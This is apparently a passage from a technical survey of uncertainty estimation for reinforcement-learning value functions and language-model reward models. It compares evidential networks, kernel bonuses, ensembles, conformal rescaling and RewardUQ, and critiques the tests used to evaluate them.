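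The result is a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution, which expresses a belief about both the mean and the noise variance of a normal distribution. Charpentier and colleagues use its entropy as the epistemic uncertainty, but the same parameters also give the variance of the mean in closed form, as the expected noise variance divided by $n_{\text{post}}$. For a noise variance of 27.6 and 100 units of evidence, this is 0.276, the correct value for the noisy action after 100 tries. An evidential network can therefore represent the effect of noisy rewards, which RND and the kernel scores with a fixed $\lambda$ cannot.

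This depends on $n$ growing with the number of examples, as a count does. But a density over features integrates to 1 however many examples there are, so, as with the Morse score, the designer has to choose the constant that converts it into evidence.

Charpentier and colleagues also try deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of features that the network learns at the same time. It computes a kernel score for each action from a limited set of learned reference points instead of the full dataset. In their version, the Gaussian process's variance does not separate ignorance from noise.

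### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The usual complaint about density and distance scores is that they measure novelty, whereas an agent needs to know how wrong a value could be. Suppose an agent has never tried two actions whose features are equally far from the data. One can change the return by at most 0.01, while the other opens a door to a room that may hold a reward of 1. Both actions get the same score, but their possible errors differ by a factor of 100. A score can also be too low. With RND, for example, one try can make a noisy action familiar while its mean return is still poorly known.

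To test how closely novelty tracks harm for robot policies, Keller and colleagues altered the robot's starting situation in various ways and compared how well each score detected a change with how much that change reduced the robot's success. The rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.79 for their two kernel scores and the ensemble, so novelty was a useful guide to harm. But among changes that a kernel score detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others made the robot fail every time. Some rearranged scenes that the score detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points. These tests concern the success of a policy that imitates demonstrations. A learned value function could be wrong in other ways, for example because its training targets were wrong.

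The same complaint applies to many variances. The variance of a very wide value ensemble does not depend on the rewards, and neither does that of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. Keller and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Across ten tasks, the rank correlation between certainty and success was 0.77 for their lighter kernel score, 0.75 for the best two-policy ensemble score, and 0.82 for a count of each task's demonstrations. A variance estimate needs information about rewards, noise or later values to measure value error rather than only novelty.

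### What the features hide

A distance score can detect only the differences that its features preserve. Keller and colleagues show this by computing the same kernel score from different parts of one policy. The table gives the probability that an altered starting situation gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. The first two scores use a single input before the network combines it with the others. The next two use features of the whole policy, taken from either its processed inputs or the layer that produces its movements.

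| Change | Instruction only | Robot state only | Processed inputs | Movement layer | Two-policy ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly reworded | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Reported hand position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction for objects not in the scene | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The score based on processed inputs misses the wrong hand position completely, although its features include the robot's state. That state supplies only eight of 2,888 numbers, and the method compresses all 2,888 to 512, so the change probably disappears among the rest. In the last row, by contrast, the instruction and the scene are each familiar, and only features that combine them show the mismatch.

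Features from late in a network also omit any difference the network has learned to ignore, a problem known as feature collapse. O'Donoghue and colleagues' local term has the same problem. Some methods train a network to preserve distances, but Keller and colleagues avoid them because they would require changing and retraining the policy. An ensemble is less prone to feature collapse if each member learns its own features, though the members can all learn to ignore the same difference.

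### From a score to a bound on the value

All the scores so far cover a single step, so in the corridor they would miss the uncertainty at $(1,a)$ and $(2,a)$, as RND does. Evidential training uses targets that include the next state's predicted value, but not how much evidence supports it.

Chowdhury and Oliveira solve this problem and convert novelty into value error at the same time. They represent the distribution of next states as a vector $\vartheta(s,a)$ in a function space, chosen so that the expected value of the next state is the inner product $\langle V,\vartheta(s,a)\rangle$. The agent estimates this vector as $\hat\vartheta$ from recorded transitions. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so the error in the expected next value satisfies

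$$\big|\langle V,\vartheta-\hat\vartheta\rangle\big|\le\lVert V\rVert\,\lVert\vartheta-\hat\vartheta\rVert\le\lVert V\rVert\,\frac{\beta}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\sqrt{u(s,a)}.$$

The second step holds with high probability for a suitable $\beta$, which grows slowly with the amount of data. The term $u(s,a)$ is the kernel score, and $\lVert V\rVert$ is the norm of the value function at the next step. Novelty matters only to the extent that the next states can differ in value. If there is no next step, $V$ and the possible error are both zero.

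The agent adds this bound to the value at every step of an episode, working backward from the last step $H$:

$$Q_h(s,a)=R(s,a)+\langle V_{h+1},\hat\vartheta(s,a)\rangle+B_V\,\frac{\beta}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\sqrt{u(s,a)}, \qquad V_h(s)=\min\Big\{H,\;\max_a Q_h(s,a)\Big\}$$

The kernel score is defined for every pair, including unrecorded ones, so the value of the third state in the corridor includes the bonus for the untried action. The recursion carries that bonus back to $(2,a)$ and $(1,a)$.

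The algorithm, however, replaces the norm of the actual value function with a fixed upper limit $B_V$, so the bonus at each step is novelty times a constant, even at the last step, where the exact bound would be zero. The actual norm does put the bonus in units of reward, but using it would help only in part because it is a single number for each step and cannot distinguish the door to the promising room from the harmless action. The recursion also adds standard deviations instead of variances, which is too cautious if the errors at different steps are independent.

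In return, Chowdhury and Oliveira can prove a bound on the regret, the total reward the agent loses by exploring. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound after $N$ steps is of order $H\gamma_N\sqrt N$, where $\gamma_N$ measures how much $N$ observations can reveal about a function with the given kernel. For the Gaussian kernel in $d$ dimensions, $\gamma_N$ grows like $(\log N)^{d+1}$. With two dimensions and a million steps, $\gamma_N$ is about 2,600 before constants and $\sqrt N$ is 1,000, so their product of 2.6 million exceeds the number of steps. The bound becomes informative only for much longer training or very simple problems.

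The proof also makes the strong assumption that every value function the recursion could produce, including its bonuses and maxima, belongs to the chosen function space and has a norm of at most $B_V$. Chowdhury and Oliveira relax this to allow value functions within a distance $\zeta$ of the space, but this widens the bonus and adds a loss of $4\zeta N$. With $\zeta=0.01$ and a million steps, that loss is 40,000, or 0.04 per step, and more data doesn't reduce the loss per step.

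## How do the estimates compare when they are tested?

Chowdhury and Oliveira's bound requires a limit on the norm of the value function, which designers rarely know. Most other methods offer no guarantee once a neural network learns from its own predictions, so researchers have to test the estimates experimentally. They compare the estimates with measured value errors, use them to detect unfamiliar states, count how often intervals contain the true value, or look at the agent's final return or regret.

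### Measuring the value error

The most direct test requires the true value of a state-action pair. To estimate it, the researcher sets a simulator to that state, takes the action, follows the policy and records the discounted return. The average over $m$ such runs is the reference value. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of similar size at every step, each run must last about 460 steps before the rewards left out make up less than 1% of the total discounted return.

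The reference is itself only an estimate. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026), which values reasoning steps by sampling complete continuations, uses a standard bound on its error. With returns between 0 and 1, the average of $m$ runs is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2m}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1-\eta$. For $\eta=0.05$, 16 runs guarantee an error of at most 0.34, and getting it down to 0.05 takes 738 runs.

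This noise can make a bad uncertainty estimate look good. Suppose a value function correctly predicts 2 for the noisy action in the one-state world. The average of 16 rewards has a standard deviation of 1.3, so the prediction appears to be wrong by about 1. At the steady action, the apparent error is zero. An estimate that measures only the noise in the returns would correlate with the apparent error, even though the value function makes no error at either action.

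Even with a perfect reference, a good uncertainty estimate can have a low correlation with the size of the error. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 at half of the pairs and 2 at the other half, and the estimate gives these standard deviations exactly. The correlation is only 0.39, because a single error can be small even where large errors are likely. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too small.

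### Detection and coverage

The detection score needs no true values, but it uses only the order of the estimates and depends heavily on which unfamiliar states the researcher chooses.

Coverage tests the scale of the estimates. If an agent reports 90% intervals, about 90% of them should contain the true value. But average coverage can be right even when coverage is far too low in some places. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 at the 90% of state-action pairs that are familiar and 1 at the rest. An interval of ±0.23 at every pair then has about 90% coverage on average, but 98% at familiar pairs and 18% at unfamiliar ones.

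In the example below, each estimate does well on one test and badly on at least one other. The intervals extend two estimated standard deviations in each direction.

| Pair or test | Actual error | Novelty score | Error score, ten times too small | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, steady rewards | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Familiar, noisy rewards | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, little at stake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
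| Unfamiliar, much at stake | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Detection score | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with error | – | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Coverage | – | 75% | 0% | 100% |

### Why a higher return proves little

An agent's return also depends on how it uses the uncertainty estimate, and on luck. In the third state of the corridor, action *a* gives a reward of 1. Suppose the value of the untried action *b* has a mean of 0 and a correct standard deviation of 0.71. An agent that adds one standard deviation to the mean gives *b* a score of 0.71 and never tries it. An agent that follows the same rule, but whose estimate of the standard deviation is twice the correct size, gives *b* a score of 1.4 and tries it. If *b* gives a reward of 2, the agent with the worse estimate receives twice as much reward from then on.

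Tuning the bonus weight separately for each method removes this advantage, but the return can then no longer be used to test the scale of the estimates. The task-rejection test of universal value-function uncertainties doesn't test the scale either. A change can even improve exploration when the estimates no longer represent a posterior. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, for example, absolute remainders worked better than signed ones.

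### Four methods in the same agent

In an early comparison, Charpentier and colleagues added four uncertainty methods to the same DQN agent: dropout and an ensemble, which need several predictions, and deep kernel learning and an evidential network, which need only one pass. They tested each method on balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. All methods used the same encoder, and each result is an average over five seeds.

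With random exploration, the methods learned at similar speeds, although the ensemble did not reliably keep its reward high on the pole task. Random exploration does not use the uncertainty estimates, so this comparison barely tests them.

The methods differed more in how their uncertainty changed during training. Only the evidential network's uncertainty fell. The other methods' uncertainty rose or did not settle, which violates the requirement that an agent become more confident as it trains in one environment. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each method's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1, so only the trends can be compared, not the sizes. A rise may also not be a flaw in the estimate. On the pole task, an agent that balances the pole for longer collects more reward, and disagreement about larger values can be larger in absolute terms.

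The detection test replaced the states with random noise. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network detected these states very reliably, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Deep kernel learning passed even though its uncertainty had not fallen during training. Pure noise is easy for both successful methods to detect because their uncertainty is designed to grow far from the data. A harder test applied gradually stronger disturbances to the states, actions or transitions. The same two methods again gave disturbed states a higher uncertainty, but disturbed actions were the hardest to recognize.

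Charpentier and colleagues also compared agents that draw values from the epistemic distribution with agents that draw from the aleatoric one. They could not include deep kernel learning, because it does not separate the two. With the other three methods, agents using epistemic draws learned much faster and earned higher rewards in disturbed environments. This is good evidence for separating ignorance from noise, but it does not show which method estimates ignorance most accurately, since none of the tests measured value errors.

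### When an unfamiliar action is harmless

Detection tests can also count correct knowledge as a failure. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors on a task in which an agent moves along a line toward position 0. The paper's own detector uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded actions. It adds noise to a new action, uses the network to remove it, and scores the action by the distance between the result and the original. This detector separated recorded from unrecorded actions well, while an ensemble of environment models often classified unrecorded actions as familiar. The test counts that as an error even if the models correctly predict what those actions do.

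Wang and colleagues attribute the ensemble's failure to its mixing of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A simpler possibility is that the models agree about unrecorded actions because they predict the effects of those actions correctly. If the next position is just the old position plus the step, the models can learn this rule from a few examples and apply it everywhere.

The DOSER agent distinguishes between unfamiliar actions. It treats one as beneficial if the predicted next state is familiar and has at least as high a value as the state that the best recorded action leads to. It gives beneficial actions a bonus and penalizes the other unfamiliar ones. On nine datasets of simulated robots, with four seeds, the average score was 93.2. It was 92.1 without the bonus and 91.6 with a penalty on every unfamiliar action. The differences are small, but all three versions use the same detector,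 so a higher score doesn't show that an agent has a better uncertainty estimate.

### Disagreement near and far from the data

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared the disagreement among five predictors with their prediction errors on a simulated running robot. A world model represents the environment internally as a vector of features and predicts how that vector changes after a series of actions. The five predictors shared the same image features but started training from different random weights.

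When a policy for the task controlled the robot, the rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). When the robot acted randomly, the correlation was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080). A follow-up varied the starting situations and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either became less familiar.

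Disagreement could still pass a detection test under these conditions. It might be higher for every random sequence than for every familiar one without showing which random sequences the model predicts worst. That could be enough for an offline agent that only has to avoid unfamiliar regions, but not for an agent that has to choose among unfamiliar actions.

An obvious remedy is to combine disagreement with distance from the training data. An equal-weight combination improved the rank correlation by 0.024 for the five original predictors. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without any refitting, to two other kinds of world model, with three training runs each:

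| World model | Disagreement | Distance | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The combination was slightly but reliably worse than disagreement alone in both cases, and distance did worst. Keller and colleagues found that their distance scores did about as well as an ensemble, but they compared kinds of altered scene, not individual predictions. Vakalis's test covers one task, so it rules out this formula as a general rule but not every use of distance.

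All these correlations are with prediction error, which can differ greatly from value error. In another of Vakalis's experiments, LeWorldModel predicted the overall change in features after an action in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that determines the robot's speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Because the reward in this task depends on speed, a model can predict the features almost correctly and still produce a badly wrong value estimate.

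Errors in predicted rewards are also an unsafe substitute. Across five sizes of TD-MPC2, the reward-prediction error stayed between 0.03 and 0.09, but the return fell as errors in task variables such as speed grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90. These results show that a small reward error does not guarantee useful predictions, though five related models on one task are weak evidence for a general law.

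### Conformal rescaling

If an estimate ranks states well but has the wrong scale, held-out data may help to correct it. UNIQ, the offline agent of Upadhyay, uses split conformal prediction for this. It sets aside 20% of the recorded transitions and calculates how far the ensemble's mean value $\bar V$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation on each one:

$$\alpha_i = \big|\,r_i+\gamma \bar V(s_i')-\bar V(s_i)\,\big|$$

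It then sorts the $n$ residuals and takes the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold $\hat q$. With 99 residuals, this is the 90th smallest. The rescaled uncertainty is $u(s)=\sigma(s)/\hat q$, where $\sigma(s)$ is the ensemble's standard deviation.

This rescaling makes the uncertainty comparable between tasks with different units of reward if the spread grows with the rewards. The spread of the five tables' estimates for the untried action does not grow with the rewards, so if larger rewards multiply $\hat q$ by 100, the same uncertainty looks a hundred times smaller after rescaling.

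Conformal calibration guarantees that a new residual is at most $\hat q$ with at least 90% probability. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but only if the old and new residuals are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Transitions drawn at random from one dataset meet this condition, but those the learned policy would produce generally do not, because the policy visits other states and takes other actions. The guarantee also applies only to the value function at the time of calibration, so UNIQ recalculates $\hat q$ every 5,000 training steps.

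Moreover, residuals don't measure the error in the values. Suppose the corridor's records contain only the first two transitions, each many times. Every table fits both exactly, so the residuals and the threshold are all zero, however wrong the values are. Noise can instead make the threshold too large. If the records contain many tries of the noisy action from the one-state world and nothing else, about a fifth of the residuals are 8 even when the agent knows that the mean is 2, so the threshold is 8.

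The guarantee limits the residuals but not the spread, so it does not support Upadhyay's further claim that $u$ exceeds 1 in at most 10% of familiar states. In the corridor example, the threshold is zero but the spread is 0.57 in the first recorded state and 0.64 in the second, so $u$ is far above 1 in both. Elsewhere, Upadhyay more accurately describes $\hat q$ as a global scale factor, not a guarantee for each state.

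UNIQ uses $u$ to set how optimistic a state's value is. The value is close to the highest values among the recorded actions in well-covered states and moves toward the average over those actions in uncertain states. The separate penalty in the training targets, $\kappa\sigma$, still uses the raw spread, so the rescaling does not make $\kappa$ comparable between tasks.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine robot datasets, with three seeds. The published averages are 81.6 for IQL, the method UNIQ builds on, and 92.9 for EDAC. UNIQ beat IQL on every dataset, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. These scores do not show how much the rescaling contributed.

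In an ablation on four datasets with one seed, Upadhyay reports that removing the rescaling lowered the score on a hopping dataset from 59.3 to 16.1, but $\kappa$ also changed from 0 to 1 between those runs. With $\kappa=1$ in both, the score was 13.7 with rescaling and 16.1 without. Averaged over the four datasets, rescaling still helped a little, with 48.0 against 45.2. A version with only one ensemble member, whose spread is always zero, averaged 59.1 against the full method's 59.4, so having an uncertainty estimate made almost no difference to the average return on these datasets.

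### Reward models for language models

A reward model scores a complete answer to a prompt. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and developers then use its scores to train a language model. A value function for the same task would start from an unfinished answer and predict the average score of the finished answers that the current language model would write from it. Its targets change as the language model learns, and they often contain its own predictions. A reward model learns from fixed labels, so its uncertainty estimate does not have to carry uncertainty from later steps back to earlier ones.

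*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models. The first trains several small output networks on top of a fixed language model, the second trains several sets of small adjustments to all the language model's layers, and the third uses dropout. The fourth puts a Bayesian linear model on the language model's features, which gives the same kind of formula as the local term of O'Donoghue and colleagues. The main training set had about 62,000 preference pairs, and the test used RewardBench, a standard collection of such pairs.

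Each method gives an interval for the reward of each answer. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and punishes confident mistakes. For example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 40 of these and about 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. With the weight of 0.2 used in the comparison, its score is

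$$\frac{40}{80+0.2\times20}-\frac{4}{20+0.2\times80}=0.37.$$

A second measure, coverage, checks whether the intervals for the preference probabilities are too narrow. Very wide intervals always pass this check, but their main score is zero because no prediction counts as confident.

The Bayesian linear model came first in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small output networks on the main training set. The starting model mattered more than the choice between methods. Both the linear model and the ensemble keep the language model fixed, and they did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing improvements, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was similar for all four methods, partly because the selection of settings had already excluded badly calibrated versions.

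The intervals also ignore the dependence between the two rewards. Suppose each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the rewards, which decides the preference, then has a standard deviation of about 0.45, but intervals of one standard deviation around each reward allow it to vary by 2 in either direction. A method that captured the dependence could be confident about many more pairs, but this comparison would not reflect that advantage.

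*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, so it does not show which estimate produces the best language model. Its results also do not carry over directly to critics, the value functions that some algorithms train alongside a language model. A critic's errors are relatively easy to measure, because a language model can restart from any unfinished answer and complete it many times, as in *Advantage-Guided Gate*. But if a reward model scores those completions, the reference value contains the reward model's own errors, which the test cannot detect.
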